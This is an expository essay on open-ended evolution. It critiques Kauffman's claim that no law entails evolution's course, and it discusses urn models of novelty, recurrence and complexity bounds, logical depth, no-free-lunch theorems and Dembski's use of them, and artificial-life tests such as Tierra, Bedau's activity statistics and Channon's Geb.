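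1. A law of motion needs a space of possible states. The edges of a billiard table limit where the balls can be, and without knowing the edges nobody could solve Newton's equations for the balls.
2. The variables that matter in evolution include functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes sounds, but only the pumping helps keep the animal alive, so pumping is its function.
3. The uses of any object are indefinite in number. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish.
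4. These uses have no natural order, as whole numbers do.
5. So no algorithm can list all the uses of a thing or, in general, find a new one.
6. Evolution keeps finding new uses for old parts. Water got into the lungs of some fish and left a sac of air and water, which could evolve into a swim bladder, the organ that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising.
7. So nobody can state in advance which functions and niches will matter, and the space of possibilities changes in ways that nobody can foresee.
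8. Without a space given in advance, nobody can write equations of motion for evolution, so no law entails its course.

The swim bladder also illustrates what Longo and colleagues call enablement. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Selection shaped the bladder for buoyancy, not as a home for worms. The bladder made the worm's evolution possible but did not cause it. Longo and colleagues think nobody could name all the new uses that might evolve for human body parts in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments or know that the list was complete.

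They accept that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works. Their claim is about how hearts and other new organs come to exist. They also answer the objection that physicists can already handle spaces that change size. In an open container, the number of gas particles varies, and so does the number of variables needed to describe them. But physicists already know what properties any extra particle will have. As they put it, "a new electron is an electron", whereas a new organ brings variables of a new kind, such as blood pressure.

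Kauffman and Roli (2021) extend the argument in *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm*. They add that one use of an object does not imply another, since nobody could deduce that an engine block will crack coconuts from its use as a paperweight. They then argue that set theory cannot apply to uses, because one of its axioms makes two sets identical if they have the same members, and nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. Most of mathematics rests on set theory, so they conclude that there can be no numbers, equations or probabilities for evolving functions. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats this conclusion, and Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A Third Transition in Science?*, compare its importance to that of Newton's physics and quantum mechanics.

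### Listing uses and listing states

Step 5 does not follow from steps 3 and 4. Novels have no natural order either, but a librarian can shelve them by title. A program can print every string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and it will eventually print a description of every use of a screwdriver that can be described in English. It will also print nonsense and things a screwdriver cannot do. Picking out the real uses is the hard part, because it takes knowledge of what a screwdriver does in each situation.

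Kauffman's texts also differ on how many uses a screwdriver has. The number is indefinite in 2013, infinite in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014), and indefinite or perhaps unknown in 2021. An infinite number would not by itself prevent a program from listing the uses, since a program can list the even numbers without end. "Indefinite" is the better word, but part of the indefiniteness comes from the word "use". Wedging a door and wedging a window could count as one use or two, and until somebody decides which, the question of how many uses there are has no answer, even if nobody ever uses the screwdriver.

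The argument about set theory is weaker still. The axiom specifies when two sets are identical and does not require anyone to be able to prove it. No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they print the same set of numbers, yet each program prints a definite set. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) also treats uses mathematically. It defines an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal, as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. It uses "rough sets", which were designed for cases where the known properties of a thing do not settle whether it belongs to a set. Someone still has to supply the actors, objects and environments, so a theory like this cannot predict the swim bladder.

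A deeper objection is that the physical states may be listable even if the uses are not. The possible arrangements of the particles in a pond and its surroundings include some with fish that have swim bladders, and whether a sac of air keeps a fish at a steady depth depends on the densities of air, flesh and water. Functions are fixed by the physical facts, past and present, so a complete list of physical states and histories would cover every function without naming any of them. Logic gates do not appear in the rule of the Game of Life either. When enthusiasts worked out how to make gliders carry signals, they found a new use for the glider, but the set of possible boards did not change.

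Kauffman concedes much of the basis for this objection. He accepts that quantum mechanics fixes the set of possible outcomes of a measurement, though not which one occurs. He also stresses that even if every particle in the universe were making proteins at the fastest conceivable rate, producing each possible protein of 200 amino acids once would take 10³⁹ times the universe's lifetime. Evolution can therefore visit almost none of the space, which is a good reason to think that history matters. But calculating that time requires first counting the possible proteins, of which there are 20²⁰⁰.

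Longo and colleagues reply that a new function does not belong to the space of quantum states. Selection acts on whole organisms, so they think biology has to be about organisms and their traits. They add that physicists, too, invented their spaces, after studying how things move. Their point about explanation is fair, because a list of particle arrangements would be useless for predicting what fish might evolve next if it did not indicate which arrangements are fish. The experiments with the swimming bacteria support a modest version of this point, because a complete list of 22 regulators did not show which of them could take on a new job.

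But step 8 no longer follows once the claim is about which descriptions people can write down in advance. Nobody has a law of the Game of Life in terms of guns and logic gates, yet the rule for the cells determines everything that guns and gates do. To show that no law entails evolution, Kauffman would need evidence that the laws of matter and the outcomes of chance events together do not determine its course. That would be strong emergence of the kind physicists have looked for without success. If they do determine it, evolution may be unforeseeable in the way Bedau's weak emergence allows, on a vastly larger scale.

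### Spaces that evolution builds

Erwin takes a position between the two. He accepts that sequence spaces exist beforehand, but he thinks that biologists have relied too heavily on the idea of search, and that evolution also changes its spaces in three ways:

- It adds dimensions, as when genomes grow longer.
- It adds new kinds of step, such as horizontal gene transfer, in which a cell takes up DNA from another cell.
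- It builds new spaces, by producing bodies whose features have no counterpart in earlier ones.

His main example is the origin of animals. Animal genomes are about twice the size of their ancestors', and animals control their genes in ways that their single-celled relatives do not.

Someone who believes in the library can account for the first two changes by starting with a bigger library. The space of all sequences of any length already contains the longer genomes. New kinds of step don't add points to this space, but they change which points are close together. Copying a whole strand of 100 letters produces in one step a sequence that would otherwise take 100 single-letter insertions. A lineage with the new step can therefore reach sequences that it would probably never have reached before.

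The third change is harder to reconcile with a space fixed in advance. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with three numbers, which gives a space that includes many shells no animal has ever had but has no place for a trilobite. Nobody has a set of measurements that would cover every possible body, and it is unclear what distance would mean between things as different as a mushroom and a coffee cup, to use Erwin's example.

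But Raup built the space of shells after snails and clams had evolved, by choosing what to measure. Erwin asks whether the extinction of the trilobites destroyed their space or only made it inaccessible, and leaves the question open. The answer depends on what "space" means. Extinction cannot have removed any of the bodies that physics allows, but the set of bodies that living lineages have a reasonable chance of reaching shrank when the last trilobite died, and it has grown at other times. Evolution does create possibilities in this second sense, which is consistent with the library picture.

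George Ellis, who believes in strong emergence, holds a view close to Wagner's. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), he argues that the laws of physics determine a space of all possible proteins, of which evolution has realised only some. These possibilities are the same everywhere and at all times, so they were there before the things themselves. Because living things exist, he argues, "the possibility of their existence is written into the nature of things".

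The inference holds because whatever exists must have been possible, but it tells us little, since it would hold equally if evolution had gone differently. The physicist Lee Smolin objects in *A naturalist account of the limited, and hence reasonable, effectiveness of mathematics* (2015) that positing a timeless world of possible DNA sequences and species "would add nothing and explain nothing". He asks how something can exist timelessly and without being made of matter. Ellis's point about proteins does not depend on the answer, because the laws of chemistry limit which chains can form whether or not the unformed ones exist in some other realm.

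A better objection to the idea that evolution searches a fixed space is that biologists can know which sequences are possible without knowing what those sequences do. The librarians in Borges's story are in a similar position, because they know their library contains every possible book but this doesn't help them find one worth reading. A complete table of the shapes of RNA strands 100 letters long would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, whereas the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A table of what the strands do would need a separate version for every environment, including environments that other organisms have yet to create.

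Evolution can search the space of possible sequences without a map because that space is better ordered than Borges's library, where finding a readable book gives no clue to where the next one is. A mutation always leads to a sequence one step away, and genotype networks make it fairly likely that this sequence works too. The lack of a map makes evolution hard to predict, but the possibilities could still have existed before evolution reached them.

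### An urn that adds its own colours

A simple model with coloured balls shows how a space of possibilities can grow while following an exact law. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, designed it to make the adjacent possible testable. The urn starts with a few balls, each of a different colour, and every step has three parts:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
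2. Put it back together with ρ more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls in colours that have never been in the urn.

The second part makes familiar things more likely to recur. The third makes one novelty open the way to others. With ρ = 2, ν = 1 and two balls at the start, a run might begin like this:

| Draw | Colour | Balls added | Balls in the urn | Colours never drawn | Chance that the next draw is new |
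|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Red (new) | 2 red, 1 green, 1 yellow | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Red | 2 red | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| 3 | Green (new) | 2 green, 1 white, 1 orange | 12 | 4 | 1/3 |

The growth law follows from the last column. Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t draws. Each new colour uses up one undrawn ball and brings in ν + 1, so the number of undrawn colours is about νD. If ν is smaller than ρ, most of the balls come from the second part of the step, and there are about ρt of them. The chance that the next draw is new is therefore about νD/ρt, which makes D grow in proportion to t raised to the power ν/ρ:

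```
ν < ρ     D grows like t^(ν/ρ)
ν = ρ     D grows like t / log t
ν > ρ     D grows in proportion to t
```

In the example the power is 1/2, so a run a hundred times as long has about ten times as many colours. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an earlier urn by Fred Hoppe, in which new colours appear but do not trigger others. Without this triggering, the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of t.

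Tria and colleagues found the same kind of growth in records of human activity. The power was 0.45 for words in books, so a text ten times as long has about 2.8 times as many different words. It was 0.78 for the tags users attached to web pages. The match is weak evidence for the mechanism, because ν/ρ can be set to fit each record. They also found that novelties on related subjects came in clusters, which largely disappeared when they shuffled the order of events. A version of the urn in which colours belong to families reproduced the clusters.

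But clusters can also form in a fixed space. Someone who discovers a singer and then plays ten of the singer's songs is exploring an existing catalogue. Tria and colleagues counted a song as new if it was new to the listener, and they acknowledge that they could observe only what people did, not the possibilities open to them. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (2020) points out that even inside the model, "new" can mean either a colour drawn for the first time or a colour that has just entered the urn.

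A computer can run this urn without a list of colours made in advance, by giving each new colour the next whole number. The number of colours available for the next draw keeps increasing. Yet the state of the urn is always a finite table giving the number of balls of each colour, and the set of all such tables is infinite but fixed before the run begins. So it is correct to say either that the space grows or that it stays the same, depending on whether "the space" means the colours available for the next draw or the set of all possible tables.

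This counts against Kauffman and Roli's claim that a space nobody can state in advance leaves us with "no well-founded expectations", because the growth law is an expectation about novelties that nobody has named. Kauffman and Roli make such predictions themselves. In their model, any group of existing things can combine to make a new one, and the number of descendants each thing has should follow a power law with an exponent between −1.1 and −1.35. Citations among three million US patents gave an exponent of −1.30.

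They reply that the urn's contents have no properties except colour, so the urn has "no notion of 'function'", and they accept the use of set theory for anything so abstract. The reply is fair but limited. A new colour is like a new electron, because the rule already covers everything it can do. The urn therefore shows that a space of possibilities can grow and still follow laws, but it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can foresee particular new uses.

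Barve and Wagner's simulated metabolisms are a better test of that claim, since they acquired uses that nobody had selected for. The program could find those uses because Barve and Wagner gave it a list of foods to try. Some of the proteins that form the lens of the eye began as enzymes, and testing them only on foods would never have shown that they could bend light.

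## How much a fixed rule can add

The urn designed by Tria and colleagues follows a fixed rule and never stops adding colours, so a fixed rule doesn't by itself stop a system from producing new things forever. But the urn has unlimited room and uses random draws. Mathematicians can prove limits on what a system can add when it lacks either of these.

### A finite system has to repeat

A row of w cells, each live or dead, has 2^w possible states. If the rule never changes and nothing comes in from outside, each state always leads to the same next state. Since there are only 2^w states, the row must repeat one within 2^w steps, and from then on it goes through the same cycle forever. The cycle need not include the starting state. In the Game of Life, for example, three live cells in an L become a block and stay a block.

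This argument applies to every closed, finite, deterministic system, but the limit it sets is often too distant to matter. A ten-by-ten board in the Game of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. An endless board has no such limit, and one with a glider gun never repeats a state.

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, use the recurrence limit to define open-endedness, the capacity of a system to go on producing novelty without settling or repeating. They split a system into an "organism" and an "environment", which in their experiments are usually two rows of cells, and set two conditions for the organism:

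- Unbounded evolution: its sequence of states, or of rules, does not repeat within 2^w steps, where w is its width.
- Innovation, in their sense: no isolated row of the same width could go through the same sequence of states by following a single rule throughout.

Adams and colleagues defined both conditions so that an isolated row cannot meet them. Their experiment therefore compares ways of opening a system up, and cannot test whether closed systems are open-ended.

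Their organisms follow one of the 256 elementary rules at any moment, but the rule can change at every step. Adams and colleagues tried three ways of changing the rule's eight binary digits, one for each pattern of three neighbouring cells:

- Own state: if a pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment, its digit flips. In one example only the pattern live-dead-live met this condition, and rule 30 became rule 62.
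- Environment only: the environment has eight cells, and its state supplies the eight digits of the organism's rule.
- Random: each digit flips with a probability of one half at every step.

The environment rows follow a fixed elementary rule of their own. The percentages of runs that met both conditions were:

| Width of organism | Own state, environment of equal width | Own state, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment only | Random |
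|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

At width 8, the environment-only and random versions produced no open-ended runs. Adams and colleagues conclude that only rules that depend on the organism's own state keep producing them as systems grow. They connect this with living cells, whose proteins switch their own genes on and off.

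The evidence for a trend is weak. With an environment of equal width, the own-state version overtook the others only at width 7, and its percentages vary erratically from one width to the next. The environment-only version was limited to eight cells. Widening its environment would require a new way of turning states into rules, which Adams and colleagues count as a different mechanism.

The definitions are also easy to satisfy outside cellular automata. Suppose a timer with a twelve-hour dial switches a lamp on for one hour and off for the other eleven. The lamp has two states, so in isolation it would repeat within two steps, but on the timer it repeats only after twelve hourly steps. No fixed rule for an isolated lamp could produce the same sequence, because "off" would sometimes have to lead to "off" and sometimes to "on". The lamp therefore meets both conditions, though few people would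 call it open-ended.

An organism and its environment, taken together, must also eventually repeat. In the own-state version with two rows of seven cells, the organism's state, its rule and the environment's state have 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ = 2²² possible combinations, so the pair has to repeat within about four million steps. The organism can run past its own recurrence limit because the combined system has a larger one.

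A follow-up, *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (Adams, 2021), describes two rows of three cells that change each other's rules. Open-ended runs appeared when the source of each new rule switched at random between one row's state, the other's and both. The paper also reports some open-ended runs in which a row's rule depended only on its own current state. This is puzzling, because the current state then determines the next one, and a row of three cells must repeat within eight steps. These exceptions may come from the first step, when each row had an arbitrary starting rule. The random version is easier to understand, because a new random choice enters at every step.

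### Describing a state by how it arose

A second limit applies even with unlimited room. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend what state a deterministic system is in after t steps. Instead of the state, they can send the rule, the starting state and the number t, with instructions to apply the rule t times. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

```
K(state after t steps)  ≤  K(rule) + K(start) + K(t) + a constant
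```

If a deterministic system has a fixed rule and starting state, the Kolmogorov complexity of its state after t steps is at most K(t), the length of the shortest program that outputs t, plus a constant. The constant covers the instructions for running the rule from the starting state, so only K(t) changes as the system runs. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so writing it takes about 40 binary digits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. A trillion steps can therefore add only about 40 to 50 bits. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) build on this bound in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, and Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* how slowly it lets complexity grow.

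The limit is less severe than it sounds. A simple program can print every binary string in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. After a trillion strings, its output is about 38 trillion digits long, but the program and the number of strings are enough to describe all of it. Most of the later strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and because the strings keep getting longer, their complexity has no limit. The whole stays simple while its parts grow complex because picking out one part takes information that describing the whole does not. For example, one sentence can describe Borges's library, but specifying a typical book in it takes about six million bits.

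A closed rule can produce parts of any complexity, but very complex ones take an enormous time. The program prints its first string with a complexity of a million bits only after roughly 2^1,000,000 steps. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic universe with a short rule and a simple start, where we could describe an object by giving its time, place and size. In a universe as large and old as the one we can observe, fewer than a thousand bits would pick out any place and moment, even at the smallest scales physicists use, so no small object in it could be much more complex than the rule and the start.

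Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, estimates that the parts of a higher organism share at least roughly a hundred million bits, mostly "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. If those bits are random, they came from chance events or were present in the starting state. But they might only look random. No general method can prove that a string has no short description, because a short program might produce it only after running too long for anyone to notice.

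The bound doesn't apply to systems that use chance, because their description must also include the random outcomes. A system that uses one coin toss per step can gain a trillion bits in a trillion steps instead of 40 or 50. But a machine that only records coin tosses gains complexity just as quickly, so Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to whether anything interesting has appeared.

One remedy is to count only the part of a description that isn't random. Sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that lists a set of which the object is a typical member. A record of coin tosses has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can list. But *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) shows that the output of a short program that uses chance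 almost always has low sophistication too. The set of outputs the program could have produced by step t can be described using only the program and t, and the actual output is nearly always a typical member of that set.

By this measure, chance adds bits without adding structure. A genome would count as unsophisticated if it were a typical member of "everything that could have evolved by now". That phrase is short, but listing the genomes it describes would take an enormous amount of computing. Aaronson's solution is to allow only programs that run quickly. Another is to measure the running time itself.

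### The work behind an object

Charles Bennett proposed the second remedy, logical depth. He treats the shortest program for an object as the most plausible account of where it came from, so the time that program takes measures the object's history. Bennett's post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a definition that also allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any such faster program therefore contains at least s bits of unexplained coincidence.

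| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | Low, because a short program prints them quickly |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Low, because a program that contains the tosses prints them quickly |
| The second million digits of π | Very low | Possibly high, because the known short programs take much longer than simply printing the digits would |

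Depth is a more sensible measure than Kolmogorov complexity when chance is involved. Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a deterministic program that only looks random. The organisms in that world would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as real ones. If depth is the right thing to measure, whether the accidents were truly random makes little difference to the amount of novelty in the world.

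Depth also distinguishes making something for the first time from copying it. Bennett proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. Sterile broth will not quickly produce bacteria on its own. If a single bacterium is added, the broth soon holds billions, but this growth adds little depth because copying is quick. Even an old rock is shallow if a computer can reproduce its ageing quickly. Computational irreducibility would concern the ageing process itself rather than the rock.

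A finite system with N two-state parts cannot reach a depth much greater than 2^N, because it starts repeating its states. Its depth can also fall when it erases traces of its past. Nobody can prove in general that an object is shallow. Whether physical systems can reach depths anywhere near 2^N depends on unsolved problems in complexity theory.

Aaronson and colleagues object that running time is a doubtful stand-in for complexity, because short programs can produce intricate patterns quickly, as the Game of Life does. Depth measures how much history an object needs, which rises when novelties build on earlier ones, but whether something is the first of its kind is a separate question. The first glider from the R pentomino is new on its board, but it is far too small for Bennett's measure, which becomes reliable only for objects of a few thousand bits. The billionth digits of π may be deeper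 than the millionth without being a new kind of thing.

### What no program can list

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask whether a system with a computable rule, one that a computer can follow, could keep gaining structure forever. They allow it infinitely many states, so it need not repeat. A program that prints every string would pass a simple test of ever-rising complexity, so they set a harder one, which they call "strong" open-ended evolution. Complexity must keep reaching new heights without ever falling back far, and the measure of complexity must give random strings a low score. Sophistication is one such measure, and a variant of logical depth is another.

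They apply the test to the states in which a system is adapted to its environment. A state counts as adapted if some program no longer than a fixed length can work out the environment from it. Their main theorem is that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can list the times at which they occur, or even an infinite subset of those times.

The proof starts by supposing that a program could. The hundredth adapted state would then have a simple description, consisting of that program, the system's rule and start, and the number 100. Changing only the number would describe any other adapted state. Most numbers are incompressible and contain no structure, so all the structure is in the part that stays the same. The system's sophistication would therefore keep dropping back to a low level, which cannot happen under strong open-ended evolution.

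The theorem gives a necessary condition for open-endedness but does not show that it is sufficient. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues regard their result as a path to emergence, because no initial set of rules yields the whole sequence of adapted behaviours. But running the rule still gives the state at any particular step, so nothing here is strongly emergent, even though no program can decide which steps belong on the list.

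The condition itself also seems to have a problem, because it appears that no computable system can show strong open-ended evolution across all its adapted states. If the system and its environment are both computable, a program can find adapted states by brute force. It runs every sufficiently short program on every state, a little at a time, and records the state's time step whenever one of them outputs the environment. If adapted states keep occurring, this produces an endless list of their times, which the theorem rules out.

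That would explain why the one example from Hernández-Orozco and colleagues is not computable. It is a version of Gregory Chaitin's model of evolving programs, in which each organism is a program and the fittest is the one that runs longest before stopping. Choosing the fittest requires knowing which programs ever stop, and no program can decide that in general. The researchers compare the biosphere to a vast parallel computer that approximates such answers by trying out organisms and letting the less fit die out. But an approximation is itself computable unless chance plays a part, so the example doesn't show that a living system could pass their test.

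They conjecture that similar limits hold for every adequate measure of complexity, but acknowledge that Bennett's method for generating deep strings challenges the conjecture. The theorem does not apply to actual organisms, which have finitely many states, because a program can in principle work through every state of a finite system.

### Searching without a clue

Biologists often describe evolution as a search for fit genomes, and a group of theorems limits what any search can achieve without advance information. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. In biological terms, a problem is a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genome. An algorithm uses earlier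 results to choose which genome to test next, and only tests of new genomes count.

A world with three genomes, A, B and C, each with fitness 0 or 1, has eight possible landscapes. Testing A and then B finds a fit genome in six of them. Using the result from A to choose between B and C doesn't improve the odds, because whatever the result, four landscapes remain, and B and C are each fit in two of them. The same is true of larger landscapes. Averaged over all of them, an algorithm that heads for the least fit genomes does as well as one that heads for the fittest.

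William Dembski, a mathematician who advocates intelligent design, used these theorems to argue against evolution in the book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He disputed the claim that mutation and selection can produce "specified" complexity, meaning patterns that are both improbable and describable from background knowledge. According to a review by Shallit (2002), Dembski holds that neither algorithms nor chance nor any combination of them can generate such patterns, and proposes a "Law of Conservation of Information".

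Something like this law holds for deterministic algorithms, since the bound above lets a rule add very little. If information means Kolmogorov complexity, the law fails for chance, because coin tosses can add any amount of it. Whether the law can hold for chance then depends on what "specified" means, and Shallit rejects Dembski's treatment as "pseudomathematics". The title of Wolpert's review, as given in *William Dembski and Jello* (2009), describes Dembski's account of the theorems as "written in jello".

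The usual reply to Dembski is that real landscapes are not a uniform random draw from all possible ones. In a uniform draw, the fitness of one genome gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours, so a single mutation would be as risky as replacing the whole genome. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the no-free-lunch theorem holds for a set of landscapes exactly when all of them are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the fitness values among the genomes of any landscape in it always gives a landscape in the set.

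Few sets are closed in this way. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derive a formula for the number of closed sets. For eight genomes with fitness 0 or 1, it gives 511 sets out of about 10⁷⁷. (They quote a far smaller fraction, which doesn't match their formula.) But counting sets is weak evidence because it treats all sets as equally important, much as Dembski's argument treats all landscapes as equally likely.

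Their other argument is better. It assumes that neighbouring genomes always differ in fitness by less than the greatest difference found in any landscape in the set. Shuffling the landscape with that greatest difference could put its fittest and least fit genomes side by side, which would break the limit. The set therefore isn't closed under shuffling, so even modest smoothness is enough to make the theorem fail.

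Wolpert warns that a non-uniform distribution of landscapes doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, including evolution, because the algorithm has to suit the landscapes it meets. On a landscape where fit genomes always had unfit neighbours, small mutations would do worse than blind guessing. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that searching near good solutions beats blind search when neighbouring solutions meet a suitable condition, but experiments have to show whether living things meet such a condition. The evidence on RNA is favourable, since many sequences have neighbours that fold into the same shape. Lenski's twelve populations also provide favourable evidence, as all of them became better at growing on glucose.

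Dembski can still ask why fitness landscapes suit selection so well. In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, a reply to the biologist Allen Orr, he accuses Darwinists of confusing what is realistically possible with what is merely conceivable. It is fair to demand evidence that workable paths exist, and experiments like Lenski's are the way to provide it. Much of the landscapes' suitability comes from chemistry. Changing one amino acid often alters a protein only slightly, so the new protein tends to work about as well as the old one. Selection did not have to create that regularity to make use of it.

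The theorems also assume that the landscape stays fixed during the search. Wolpert objected in his review that evolving species do not all search one fixed landscape, because each species changes the landscapes of the others. The citrate users in Lenski's flask, for example, changed the landscape of the glucose specialists.

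## Computer evolution and the attempt to keep novelty coming

Programmers can build worlds whose inhabitants change one another's fitness landscapes. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce features of living things in software, have used such worlds to test whether evolution in a computer can keep producing new things as life on Earth has. The recurrence limit on closed, finite systems hardly matters here, because these programs usually stop producing novelty much sooner.

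### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a program 80 instructions long into a block of computer memory. The program could only copy itself. Copying errors sometimes produced variants, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Ray called this world Tierra and set no goal for it, but programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

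Programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead, so they could not reproduce alone. Ray called them parasites. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Ray wrote none of these parasites, but his rules made it easy for them to evolve. A program in Tierra finds the code it needs by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and it may run code that belongs to another program. If programs could have run only their own code, one that lost its copying code would have left no offspring.

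### What has to change in the description

Whether the first parasite was a small novelty or a large one depends on how someone describes Tierra. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, base a classification on this. A "model" in their sense is a description of what a system contains. A "meta-model" is the stock of concepts for writing such descriptions, much like the key to a map. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adopted the same three kinds of novelty in 2019 but renamed them:

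| What has to change | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model already covers it | Variation: a finch's beak grows longer | Exploratory: a new species has a different number of vertebrae |
| The model, but not its concepts | Innovation: an ecosystem gains a species | Expansive: simulated creatures that only slithered evolve walking |
| The concepts themselves | Emergence: solitary individuals form colonies | Transformational: winged flight appears |

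Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts variation towards open-endedness, because a fixed space can be so large that evolution could not exhaust it within the lifetime of the universe. Banzhaf and colleagues count a new level of organisation as emergence only the first time it appears, because its concept then becomes part of the meta-model. Taylor compares every novelty with the description that applied at the start, so later cases also count.

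How a change is classified depends on the model as much as on the system. The DNA duplication that let Lenski's bacteria use citrate is an innovation in Banzhaf and colleagues' sense if the model lists a fixed set of genes, but only variation if the model allows genomes of any length and order.

Banzhaf and colleagues also identify a practical limit on new levels. If ten things at one level make up one thing at the next, a single thing nine levels up needs a billion basic parts. They therefore distinguish systems that could produce novelty forever in theory from those that produce enough of it in practice.

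### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a statistical test. They assumed that useful new things tend to last and useless ones tend not to, so they measured how long things last:

1. Choose the components to follow, such as genotypes in a program or families in the fossil record.
2. Give each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists.
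3. At each step, record the diversity, which is the number of components present, and the mean activity, which is the average of their counters.
4. Run a "neutral shadow" alongside the program. Whenever an organism in the program reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen organism in the shadow does the same. Mutation rates match, but no genotype in the shadow can last because it is well adapted.
5. Compare the two sets of counters to find the age above which a component has probably lasted because it is useful. "New activity" adds up the counters of components that are just passing this age and divides by the diversity.
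6. Subtract the shadow's activity from the program's and look at the long-term trends.

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 500, 300 and 100 steps. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 300. If comparison with the shadow leads us to count ages between 250 and 350 as newly significant, only the 300-step genotype qualifies, and new activity is 300/3 = 100.

Bedau and colleagues found three patterns:

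| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadows, and some runs of Echo |
| 2 | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Other runs of Echo |
| 3 | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents whose strings of letters determine whether they fight, trade or mate. One set of fossil data covered 7,111 families of all kinds, and another covered 3,358 families of marine animals. According to Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau also scored Tierra, and it did not match the fossil record either.

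The comparison is not quite even. The fossil data have no shadow, because Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family had to be well adapted to leave fossils at all. Recent rocks also preserve more fossils than older ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. Standish roughly estimates that if one supercontinent broke into six equal parts with almost no migration between them, diversity would rise about 3.5-fold without any change in how evolution works.

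Standish also suggests why diversity levels off in programs. In real ecosystems, the share of species pairs that interact falls as the number of species grows. In Standish's model, Ecolab, a new species inherits its parent's connections with only random additions and losses, so this share stays about the same and diversity stops growing.

"Unbounded" here means that the quantity grows at least in proportion to time. The number of colours in the urn designed by Tria and colleagues can grow forever, but only as the square root of the number of draws, so it would count as bounded. As with Crutchfield's growing models, no finite record can prove that a trend will continue.

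### Whether any program has passed

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon reported that a program called Geb had passed the test for such dynamics. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each has a small neural network that grows according to its genome, takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents, and controls five actions: mating, killing, moving forward, turning left and turning right. Channon supplied these actions and the growth rules but no goal, so an agent's success depends entirely on other agents.

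In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of agents that turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate. Signals from one another kept them going. "Rebels" then evolved that used the same signals to turn towards the circling agents. After that the networks became too complicated for Channon to interpret, so the evidence that novelty continued is statistical. In the run he describes in detail, which lasted six million steps, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept rising, as in most of his twenty runs.

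Geb passed the test differently from the fossil record. It had too few agents for diversity to keep growing, but its useful genes kept getting older while new ones kept proving useful. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for this pattern but had never observed it.

Channon then found a fault in the test: the shadow population drifts away from the real one until the comparison is no longer fair. He restarted the shadow as a copy of the real population at every snapshot and subtracted the shadow's activity gene by gene, and Geb still passed. In 2005, Stout and Spector tried to make deliberately unlifelike programs pass the revised test, and none did.

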